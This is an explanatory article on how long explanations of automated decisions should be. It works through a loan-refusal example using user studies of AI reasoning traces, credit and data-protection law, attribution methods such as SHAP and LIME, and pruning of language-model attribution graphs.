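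One group of 187 people saw only the model's answer. Another 183 saw the full chain of thought and had to press a button to see the answer. The remaining 189 saw a short summary of the reasoning and the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models scored five out of ten, so anyone who copied every answer would get half wrong.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
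| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who saw the full trace solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer. The summary made no measurable difference to performance.

People who saw the full trace overestimated their own performance the most, because they solved fewer problems but gave nearly the same estimates as the other groups. In every group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. No format helped people recognize their errors. Their confidence in an answer was only about five or six points higher, on a 100-point scale, when it was right than when it was wrong.

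Both kinds of reasoning text raised trust, and people also found the AI more interesting to use. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this enjoyment leads people to overrate their own performance. Their evidence is a statistical association within the experiment. They did not vary how enjoyable the AI was, so people may instead have enjoyed it more because they believed they were doing well.

The drop in performance may not be due to the length of the full traces. GPT-5 produced the answers and summaries for the other two groups, but its full chain of thought is not available, so the researchers used a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. Although the two models got the same score on the ten problems, their mistakes and writing styles may have differed. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. Neither difference affects the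 comparison between the summary and the answer alone, which suggests that a summary makes people trust an AI more without helping them solve problems.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked for a best length more directly. They asked 24 people in professional jobs to judge whether 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions were correct. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of them. Participants rejected an estimated 54% of the medium-length wrong answers, compared with 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones.

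This only weakly supports a medium length. The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, an average of just over two questions per length, so the medium-length mistakes may have been easier to see. The margins of error also overlap, at 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones.

Layout can matter as well as length. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they more often marked correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust and little willingness to check.

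Reasoning that is useful to a model can be unpleasant for people to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that training other models on full reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 worked better than training them on summaries of those traces. Human readers rated the full traces the hardest to understand and the most tiring, and found the summaries easier. These ratings don't show whether people would catch more mistakes by reading summaries.

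### Why no single number follows

Across these experiments, adding detail did not reliably lead to better decisions. How much people liked or trusted an explanation was also a poor measure of how much it helped them, as in the first experiment with filtered movie reviews.

The studies differ on whether more detail improves understanding, partly because they measured different things. Kulesza and colleagues counted correct statements about how the recommender worked, and a fuller set of sheets gives people more correct statements to make. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict the model's output, which someone could fail to do even after describing all eight factors accurately, because it meant adding them up in their head.

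The studies also counted different things as a "reason": a price per bathroom in one experiment, a decision tree in another and a step in an argument in a third. Four prices may take ten seconds to read, while four decision trees may take several minutes.

The same number of reasons can also cover much more of one decision than another. The top four account for 85 of the applicant's 90 points, but in a model with hundreds of small factors, the top four might account for very little. A lender would do better to choose what share of the score the reasons should cover, give as many reasons as that takes, and tell the applicant the share.

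How many reasons an applicant needs also depends on what she wants to do with them. She can contest the decision with only one reason if that reason is the incorrect one, but to apply again she needs enough reasons to see how she could bring her score below 50 points.

### Short first, with detail on request

An obvious response is to show everyone a short explanation and let anyone who wants more open the rest. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internal workings until the user asks for them. Kulesza and colleagues propose starting with the reasons for one recommendation and letting people move up to an overview of the system. Neither team tested its proposal.

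The approach depends on people opening the second layer, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Participants in the music study had all their sheets to hand and referred to the one about the current song during almost every song, but they rarely used the general sheets. This may be partly because the song sheet was the only one that changed. The overview was still the most helpful sheet for understanding the process, and half of the people who referred to it described the process correctly.

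For language models, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) includes a survey of nine people, eight of whom reported reviewing a model's reasoning "sometimes" or "often". The researchers recruited experienced users, whose average familiarity with reasoning models was 6.7 on a seven-point scale, so the figure probably overstates how often ordinary users look. It is also self-reported. Fernandes and colleagues note that ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down section, but they did not include that design in their experiment. None of these studies recorded how often people open a collapsed explanation.

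People who open the detailed explanation don't always take it in. One of the music listeners had read the complete list of the recommender's inputs several times but still asked whether the computer used song lyrics. Every participant assumed at some point that the system had information it didn't have. About one in ten people given the full reasoning traces found the text a burden, and some asked the AI to shorten it.

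A lender should therefore assume that the applicant will read only the first layer. That layer should include odd factors such as the capital letters, because she has no reason to look for them. The red message about the odd apartments helped people who had not asked for a warning. The first layer should also show how much the rest contains, so that she can decide whether to open it.

Another form of layering holds back the AI's answer until people have thought about the problem themselves. Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking users for their own reasoning first, but their results give this only limited support. The button in the full-trace group was meant to encourage people to form their own answer, and that group still did worst. However, people could press the button without writing anything down, and only about a fifth of the group described comparing the AI's reasoning with their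 own.

### Legal rules on reasons

In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to a consumer to give her the specific "principal reasons" or tell her that she may ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not specific enough. A lender that only tells her she may ask is using a layered explanation, and she may never get the reasons if she doesn't ask within 60 days.

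The official comments on Regulation B advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, though they do not set a fixed number. They cite no research for this figure, and none of the experiments above compared four reasons with a longer list. The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits a notice about a credit score to four key factors, plus the number of recent credit inquiries if that also lowered the score.

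The comments are stricter about accuracy than about detail. A lender must name the factors it actually scored, even those that seem to an applicant to have nothing to do with repaying a loan, such as the age of a car. The lender would therefore have to list capital letters in the notice if they were a principal reason. However, it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived there for too short a time.

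Our applicant could therefore receive a lawful letter that lists her credit history, card balance, payment record and length of residence. These four factors account for 85 of her 90 points. But she would not learn the points, the limit, or whether paying off her card would be enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on how the duty applies to complex algorithms. It warned lenders not to use a model's complexity as an excuse for vague reasons, or to tick the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The Bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. The duty itself would remain, because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B concerned other matters, such as how to prove discrimination.

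European law does not specify how many reasons a person must be given. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled (C-203/22) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result.

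The court also ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and easy enough to understand. It suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The ruling leaves open how detailed an explanation should be, between one sentence and a full technical description, but a lender can't defend an unreadable explanation by saying it is complete.

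Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Someone who believes such a decision has seriously harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the "main elements" of the decision. The Act doesn't define these elements, and they need not be the largest factors in a score. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR right concerns automated decisions, so the AI Act's right is likely to matter most when a person makes the decision with help from an AI system.

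Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law postponed the duties for the high-risk systems on this list until December 2027. The delay applies to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have taken effect on time. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is also in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that its system does not yet count as high-risk and that Article 86 therefore does not cover it. Until a court settles the point, an applicant refused by an automated system has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

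The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance starts instead with the kind of explanation a person needs, and lists six kinds, which cover the reasons for the decision, who is responsible for it, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on people. An organization chooses among them based on the setting, the data, how serious and urgent the decision is, and who will read the explanation. The organization gives the most important kinds first and makes the others available in a further layer.

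This approach helps because our applicant needs more than a list of factors. If she thinks the missed payment is a mistake, the name of the company that reported it and a person to contact may be more useful than a fourth or fifth reason. However, the guidance is not binding, and the regulator put it under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which changed the rules on automated decisions.

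### What a list of reasons assumes about someone's life

Principal reasons and counterfactuals both highlight a few factors and withhold the rest. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that these explanations are useful only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold. Our applicant's case shows how each assumption could fail.

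One assumption is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. If the lender mentions part-time work, the applicant may look for a full-time job. But if the job is in another town, she has to move again. This would remove the 5-point penalty for part-time work but renew the 10-point penalty for a recent change of address.

Explanations that recommend the easiest change must also compare factors measured in different units, such as dollars of debt and years of credit history. One way to do this is to measure how much each factor varies among past applicants. But the lender can't use that variation to determine how hard a change would be for a particular applicant, since paying off $2,000 might take one person a week and another two years.

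The factors in a loan decision also affect the rest of an applicant's life. She might be able to pay off her card balance with money she has saved for medical bills. This would improve her score but leave her worse off, and a list of reasons for the decision would not show that conflict.

Barocas and colleagues point out that these explanations are also based on the assumptions that the model is stable over time, responds to each factor in only one direction and has only two possible outcomes. If the applicant pays off her card and waits until the missed payment no longer counts, she will have 45 points, which is low enough for approval under the present limit. But the lender will turn her down again if it has meanwhile decided to refuse anyone with 40 points or more. A lender might penalize a very low card balance as well as a high one, or approve her at an interest rate she can't afford.

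This criticism is strongest when people use the reasons as advice. It is much weaker when they use them to find an error, because the applicant can show that she made the payment without changing anything about her life. A lender could reduce the risk of bad advice by stating how long the current rules will apply, or by promising to approve her if she makes the changes it recommends.

Giving several alternatives would also help. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an early proposal for this kind of explanation, suggests that a varied set of changes will often be more informative than the single smallest one. It also recommends combining changes that go together, such as a new income and a new career. The applicant could then pick the option that suits her, and the lender would not have to guess which one that is.

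However, more alternatives make the explanation longer and reveal more of the model. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. Our lender's points table is so simple that a competitor could work out most of it from a few well-chosen counterfactuals.

They also identify a paradox in how these explanations try to respect people's autonomy. The explanations are meant to let the applicant decide what to do, but to choose which reasons would help her decide, the lender has to know or make assumptions about her savings, family and plans. It must either ask for more personal information or make part of the decision for her.

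Barocas and colleagues object that explanations of this kind give decision makers unchecked power, since the lender chooses which factors to highlight. Regulation B limits that choice, because a lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the official comments accept more than one method of identifying the principal reasons, so two lenders with identical scoring systems could give the same applicant different reasons and both comply.

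## How do algorithms turn many factors into a short list?

A lender can choose its principal reasons by looking for the factors that contributed most to a refusal, factors that would have been enough for a refusal, or changes that would have led to approval. In the loan example, all of these methods can return the same pair of factors, but the pair means something different under each method.

The applicant's points are 30 for credit history (A), 25 for card balance (B), 20 for the missed payment (C), 10 for the change of address (D) and 5 for part-time work (E), and the limit is 50. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each factor adds either its listed points or nothing.

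### Keeping the largest contributions

The most obvious method ranks the factors by attribution and keeps the top k. With k = 2, the applicant's list is A and B, which account for 55 of her 90 points.

The points table supplies these attributions directly. For a complex model, somebody has to calculate them, and removing one factor at a time doesn't work well. Without A, the applicant would still have 60 points and the lender would still refuse her. Removing any other single factor wouldn't change the decision either, so by this test, none of them would appear to have affected it.

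Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the problem by adding the factors one by one in every possible order and averaging the change that each factor makes when it arrives. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the attribution tool SHAP on this idea. A SHAP explanation is a sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Here M is the number of factors, and zᵢ is 1 if factor i is present and 0 if it is absent. The starting value φ₀ is the model's average output, and φᵢ is the attribution of factor i:

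φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that doesn't contain i. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the factors in S are known, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the model's output, a missing factor must get zero, and a factor's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other factors. Shortening the list to k factors breaks the first condition. If the list shows only factor A with 30 points and factor B with 25, a reader can't tell that the omitted factors add another 35.

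The ranking also depends on the starting value. For a model that only adds up its factors, Lundberg and Lee calculate a factor's attribution as its weight times the difference between this person's value and the average value. Suppose the average applicant has 20 points for a short credit history, 5 for card balance, 5 for missed payments, 2 for a change of address and 3 for part-time work, a total of 35. A then gets only 10 of the 55 points that separate our applicant from the average, and the top two factors are B and C.

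The choice between explaining the score and explaining the decision also matters. To explain the decision, let v(S) be 1 if the factors in S alone reach 50 points and 0 if they don't. The five factors can be added in 120 orders, and in 44 of them A is the factor that raises the total to 50 or more.

| Factor | Points | Points above the average applicant | Share of orders in which it tips the decision |
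|---|---|---|---|
| A: short credit history | 30 | 10 | 37% |
| B: high card balance | 25 | 20 | 28% |
| C: a missed payment | 20 | 15 | 28% |
| D: recent change of address | 10 | 8 | 3% |
| E: part-time work | 5 | 2 | 3% |

B is worth more points than C, but they tie in the last column because swapping one for the other never changes whether a group of factors reaches 50. A list of two factors would therefore contain A and either B or C, chosen arbitrarily.

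Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because it involves every possible set of factors. Five factors form 32 sets, but 30 form more than a billion. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of these sets, often assuming that the factors vary independently.

SHAP can also give a misleading ranking even when the arithmetic is exact. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second input is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. The average output is 0.75.

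When both inputs are 1, the first alone fixes the output, so the second is irrelevant. But learning the first input before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so the first input's SHAP value is zero, while the irrelevant second input's is 0.25. A list limited to the one input with the largest SHAP value would therefore include the irrelevant input and leave out the one that fixes the output.

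Létoffé and colleagues want to keep the Shapley formula but base v(S) on whether the factors in S guarantee the output, as in the last column of the loan table. They use small models to prove that the fault can occur, but they don't show how often it affects the rankings that lenders or hospitals use.

Ranking can also hide evidence against the output. In *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024) explained why an image model labeled a street scene "parking lot" with 52% probability. They removed one kind of object at a time and scored each kind from 0 (least supportive of the label) to 10 (most supportive). Removing the cars cut the probability to 17%, so cars scored 10. Removing the driveways raised it to 76%, so driveways scored 0, and the accompanying picture grays them out along with everything else that scored below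 5. Ranking by the size of the effect, regardless of its direction, would have put driveways second.

Choosing a version of SHAP by its scores on technical benchmarks may not help readers much. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared such benchmarks with 3,735 instances of people working with an AI system. The benchmarks poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt in their decisions. The experiments on reasoning traces showed that clarity and confidence are weak goals anyway.

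### Fitting a model that has room for only a few factors

LIME, the method behind the colored words in the movie-review experiment, sets the length of the list before it calculates the weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, defined the explanation as the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model. L measures how badly g imitates f on cases similar to the one at hand, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In their version for text, Ω is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, so a longer list can never win, however accurate it is. The method works as follows:

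1. Make many variants of the case by deleting words at random.
2. Run the original model on each variant.
3. Give more weight to variants that resemble the original (this is π in the formula).
4. Select K words with lasso, a form of regression that shrinks small weights to zero.
5. Fit the weights of those K words again, minimizing the weighted sum of squared errors.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a fixed K, the number of factors in the list, and left other values to future work. They suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle.

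With K = 2, LIME also returns A and B when it explains the applicant's score, but the refitting in its last step can make their weights differ from their points. If each variant is equally likely to keep any number of her five factors, from none to all, and we ignore the weighting by similarity, the best two-factor model gives A about 39 points and B about 34. Variants that keep A or B also tend to keep C, D and E, so the weights for A and B include part of the effect of the factors that LIME dropped. A top-k list would keep the true values of 30 and 25.

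If LIME explains the decision instead of the score, B and C are again interchangeable. The random variants determine whether B or C appears on the list with A, so the applicant could get a different second reason if the lender ran the program again.

A short list can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME's list for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model had learned to recognize message headers, which the accuracy figure didn't show.

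LIME can't report anything outside the vocabulary its users choose for it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". Sepia covers the whole picture, so no list of picture regions can explain that label. A weighted list can also be inaccurate when the model's behavior changes sharply among similar cases. Ribeiro and colleagues note that software can measure this error on the variants and show it to the user, which seems worth doing every time. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that people can rely on an approximation only if they know where it is accurate and where it fails.

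### Finding factors that would have been enough

A sufficient set is a group of factors that fixes the output whatever values the others take. For the applicant, any group worth at least 50 points is sufficient. Four of these are minimal, which means that they stop being sufficient if any member is taken away:

- {A,B}, with 55 points
- {A,C}, with 50 points
- {B,C,D}, with 55 points
- {B,C,E}, with 50 points

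Researchers in this area call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find one by starting with all the factors and removing them one at a time. After each removal, a solver checks whether the remaining factors still guarantee the output. If they don't, the factor goes back in. To run this check on a neural network, they translate the network into equations and inequalities that the solver can handle.

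The order of removal affects the result. If the lender tries to drop the applicant's smallest factors first, it can remove E, D and C, which leaves {A,B}. If it starts with A, it can remove A because the other four factors still total 60 points. It then has to keep B and C but can remove D, which leaves {B,C,E}. Both answers are correct, although {B,C,E} omits her largest factor and includes her smallest.

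This procedure needs only one check per factor. Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder, because the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of factors. In their 2018 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues could not find the smallest sets for all the applicants in the Australian credit data within their half-hour limit, although each applicant had only 14 factors.

The sets they did find for those applicants, which were minimal but not necessarily the smallest possible, contained 8.8 factors on average and ranged from one to all 14. Across their data sets, the average set kept about 60% of the factors. A lender could not fit most such sets into a letter with four reasons, and a set cut to four would lose its guarantee. This is a serious practical weakness of the method that faster computers won't fix.

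Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, get shorter lists by relaxing the guarantee. An anchor is a rule under which the model nearly always gives the same output. They define two quantities for a rule R:

precision(R) = the share of random variants satisfying R for which the output stays the same

coverage(R) = the share of all random variants that satisfy R

The algorithm looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those with at least 95% precision. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. When two candidates are hard to tell apart, it tests more variants. Because it estimates precision from a sample, it may accept a rule whose true precision is below 95%, but users can set a limit on that risk.

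Suppose the variants include each of the applicant's factors half the time, independently of the others. A alone has a precision of 75%. B and C together reach 87.5%, because they lead to refusal unless A, D and E are all absent. {A,B} and {A,C} reach 100%, so either could be the anchor. If the lender lowered the threshold to 85%, {B,C} would also qualify, even though B and C total only 45 points and would not have caused a refusal by themselves.

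Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students saw explanations of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases, or answered "I don't know". After one explanation, those with anchors were right 93% to 100% of the time when they made a prediction, depending on the task. With LIME, the range was 57.5% to 98.1%.

But the students with anchors made far fewer predictions. When predicting people's incomes, they answered 43% of cases and got all of those right. With LIME, they answered 89% and got 68% of those right, so they gave more correct answers overall but also many more wrong ones. Anchors therefore suit someone who needs to know when an explanation stops applying. Their advantage in accuracy on the income task disappeared after a second explanation.

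Anchors get long for borderline cases. When the income model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor had to include nine of the 12 facts on file about him. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be the better choice for such cases. The anchor would also be long for an applicant with exactly 50 points. Removing any factor that counted against her would reverse the decision, so the only sufficient set would contain every such factor.

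Strict guarantees have become faster to compute, but mainly for a narrower claim. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation over a limited region around the original input, so inputs left out of the explanation may vary only within that region rather than take any value. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of limit. Its program calculates upper bounds on the combined effect of many pixels, so it can discard pixels in batches instead of checking each one.

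For one network that recognizes road signs, FAME found sets averaging 322 pixels in about seven seconds, while an earlier method took 185 seconds and kept 338. On another of the four networks tested, FAME's sets were slightly larger than the earlier method's. The shortest explanations, for a network that reads handwritten digits, averaged 114 of 784 pixels. A person can take in that many pixels as a highlighted patch of a picture, but a letter listing 114 factors would be useless. The guarantee for the digits also covered only changes of up to 0.05 in each pixel outside the set. In the loan example, a similar guarantee would be that the applicant is refused as long as their other factors stay almost the same.

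Another proposal is to rank factors by how many minimal sufficient sets they belong to. B and C each belong to three of the applicant's four sets and A to only two, so B and C would rank highest. But *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that counting these sets by size is intractable for nearly every interesting kind of model.

### Finding the fewest changes

A sparse counterfactual is a list of the fewest changes that would reverse the output. If x describes the applicant and x′ is an altered version of her, the algorithm minimizes

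the number of factors on which x′ differs from x, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

She has to lose more than 40 points to fall below the limit. No single factor contributes that many points, but each of the pairs {A,B}, {A,C} and {B,C} does. The list leaves out any factor that doesn't need to change, even if it contributed heavily. The list {B,C}, for example, leaves out A, her largest factor.

Létoffé and colleagues use a slightly looser definition, in which every change on the list must be necessary but a different list may be shorter. This adds a fourth set, {A,D,E}, because removing all three factors would leave her with 45 points, while removing any two would leave at least 50.

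A program that has all four minimal sufficient sets can work out all four sets of changes, and vice versa. To win approval, the applicant has to remove at least one factor from every sufficient set. Removing B and C does this because {A,B} contains B, {A,C} contains C, and the other two sets contain both. Likewise, every sufficient set contains at least one factor from every set of changes.

This relationship helps when some factors are fixed. If the applicant can't change her credit history, {B,C} is the only set of changes left. She can pay off her card now, but she has to wait for the missed payment to stop counting, or have it corrected if it is a mistake. The set {A,C} shows why nothing else will be enough. Even if she pays off the card, finds full-time work and stays at her address until the move no longer counts, A and C will still add up to 50 points.

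An algorithm limited to B and E, the changes she can make this year, would therefore find no answer, and the lender should tell her so.

A change can be mathematically valid without being sensible. Létoffé and colleagues point out that these sets also describe adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to change a model's output. If a lender's model penalized capital letters heavily enough, retyping the form in lowercase could be the smallest change that gets an application approved. An auditor could use that finding, but it would be poor financial advice for the applicant.

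### Why the lists differ

The following table sets out the applicant's shortest lists when the methods use the points table as it stands.

| Method | Question | Shortest list | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attributions, k = 2 | Which factors added the most points? | {A,B} | The other 35 points |
| LIME on the score, K = 2 | Which two factors best imitate the score in similar cases? | {A,B} | Separate effects of C, D and E |
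| Smallest sufficient set | Which factors would have been enough for a refusal? | {A,B} or {A,C} | Other routes to refusal |
| Fewest changes | What would have to be different for approval? | {A,B}, {A,C} or {B,C} | Factors that can stay as they are |
| Fewest changes, credit history fixed | What would have to be different if A can't change? | {B,C} | A, the largest factor |

{A,B} is a correct answer to each of the first four questions, so an applicant whose letter lists only those two factors can't tell which question they answer. She might assume that she has to deal with her credit history, when {B,C} would also be enough. She might also assume that the missed payment hardly mattered, although it could replace B in two of the other lists.

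{B,C} shows most clearly that the questions are separate. Removing B and C is enough for approval, but B and C alone would not have been enough for refusal. When an applicant's total is well over the limit, as hers is, several different sets of factors are each enough for refusal. Any one of these sets explains the refusal, but approval requires removing at least one factor from every set.

A lender that wants to help her reapply should give {B,C} and say that both changes are necessary. If she wants to check the decision, the full table of points would help her more than any of these lists, and with only five factors there is little reason to shorten it.

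The choice of method is harder to see once the lender's software has made it, because a letter normally lists the factors but not the question used to select them. The lender could solve this by adding one sentence, such as "These two factors alone were enough for us to refuse your application."

### Fitting the list to the listener

None of these methods uses information about the reader, so each would produce the same list for a loan officer and a first-time borrower. Early AI systems had the same limitation. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) describes the first explanations as basic traces of a system's reasoning, provided on the assumption that the reader would understand technical information.

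In 1982, Jerold Wallis and Edward Shortliffe described a prototype medical expert system that adapted its explanations to different users. An expert system reasons with rules that specialists supply, and the rules in this one linked medical causes to their effects. Wallis and Shortliffe scored the rules for complexity and importance so that the program could compare the scores with a user's expertise and choose which parts of a chain of reasoning to show. A specialist doesn't need the elementary steps, and a student may not follow the most technical ones.

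The importance and complexity scores serve different purposes. Suppose the lender's card-balance factor measures the balance as a share of the credit limit, and the lender rates this as complex. A filter that considered only complexity would hide this factor from a first-time borrower, even though it is worth 25 points and she could act on it immediately. If the filter also considered importance, a high importance score would keep the factor on the list, perhaps with a simpler description.

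This approach needs someone to assign the scores by hand, which is feasible for a few hundred medical rules but not for millions of features in a language model. A rule's score also stays the same from case to case, even when the rule's importance changes. The missed payment is important for an applicant with 60 points, because without it she would be approved, but it doesn't change the outcome for someone with 200.

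Model reconciliation adapts to what a particular person believes instead of how much she knows in general. Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A robot's plan may look wrong to a person whose picture of the situation differs from the robot's. For example, she may wonder why it is taking the long corridor if she doesn't know that the short one is blocked. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections to her picture that makes the plan look optimal to her:

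minimize the number of corrections in E, subject to the plan being optimal in her model after E

The program needs the true model, an estimate of her model and a way to search through the differences. It leaves out everything she already has right and any mistaken belief that doesn't affect her view of the plan. In the corridor example, "the short corridor is blocked" is a complete explanation, even if she is also wrong about the robot's battery.

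The same idea works for a decision. Suppose the applicant believes that the lender counts only her short credit history and part-time work, which come to 35 points, so she expects approval. In fact, the lender also counts B, C and D. Telling her about B would raise her estimate to 60 points, and telling her about C would raise it to 55, so either fact alone would lead her to expect a refusal. Telling her about D would raise it to only 45, which is not enough. The shortest explanation is therefore B or C alone, which is shorter than any list in the table above.

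Mentioning only B is also a poor guide to what she should do next. She will expect approval once she has paid off her card, but she will still have 65 points. Chakraborti and colleagues also defined a stricter kind of explanation, after which the plan must still seem optimal to the person whatever further corrections she receives. That wouldn't help here, because learning about C and D would only make the refusal look more justified.

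The problem is the goal of making the decision look right to her. A lender could instead look for the smallest set of corrections that lets her predict what would happen if she paid off the card, cleared the missed payment or did both. That set is {B,C}. With both corrections, she would estimate her total at 80 points and correctly predict that either change alone would leave her above the limit, but both would bring her below it. She still wouldn't know about the 10 points for her change of address, but they don't affect any of those three predictions.

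## How are the internal circuits of a language model cut down to a readable diagram?

An attribution graph for a language model starts with thousands of features, many without a reliable label, and up to millions of connections. Reducing it to a one-page diagram takes two steps. First, a program deletes the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. Then a researcher labels the remaining nodes, merges them into groups and decides which groups to show.

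Ameisen and colleagues describe both steps using the earlier acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG".

### From the model to a raw graph

The replacement model substitutes features for the original model's artificial neurons. For a single prompt, with the attention patterns and error nodes fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

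effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The total input to a feature is the sum of the effects that reach it, so for this one prompt the network works much like the lender's points table. The nodes of the raw graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens.

The replacement model already simplifies the computation at this stage. Each of its features can contribute to every later layer of neurons, so one feature can represent computation that the original model may spread over many layers. Paths from prompt to output averaged 2.3 steps with this design and 3.7 with a version in which each feature contributes to only one layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the one-layer version gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the other collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter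 graph is much easier to read, but the one-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph does not show it.

### Scoring the influence of each feature

The pruning program can't just keep the nodes with the strongest direct connections to the output, because many features act through other features. It works as follows:

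1. Take the absolute value of every connection, so that suppressing an output counts as much as promoting it.
2. Divide the connections arriving at each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. This gives a matrix A, in which each entry is the share of one node's input that comes from another.
3. Multiply the shares along each path between two nodes, and add up the results for all the paths. One-step paths are in A, two-step paths in A² and so on, so the total is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Here I is the identity matrix, and the expression on the right gives the whole sum in one calculation.
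4. Look up each node's influence on the output tokens in B, giving more weight to the more probable tokens.
5. Rank the nodes by influence and keep them, from the top, as long as the running total is no more than 80% of the sum.
6. Recalculate influence in the smaller graph. Score each connection by its share multiplied by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the strongest connections that together make up 98% of the total.

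Suppose "DAG" gets 40% of its input directly from a "Digital" feature and 60% from a "say DAG" feature. The "say DAG" feature gets half of its input from "Digital" and half from "Analytics". The influence of "Digital" is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70. That is more than the 0.60 for "say DAG", although "Digital" has the weaker direct connection. "Analytics" has no direct connection but still has an influence of 0.30.

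These three scores add up to 1.6 because an effect that passes through "say DAG" counts both for the feature where it starts and for "say DAG" itself. So keeping 80% of the influence means keeping 80% of this double-counted total, which is different from explaining 80% of the output. Ameisen and colleagues say their thresholds correspond only very roughly to the percentage of influence lost.

The program uses absolute values, so opposing paths don't cancel. If "Digital" promoted "DAG" directly but suppressed it through "say DAG", its score would still be 0.70, even though its net effect would be only 0.10. This is the more cautious choice, because canceling can hide an input that matters. In the earlier two-input example, SHAP gave a value of zero to the input that fixed the output, because its effects canceled.

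### What the thresholds remove

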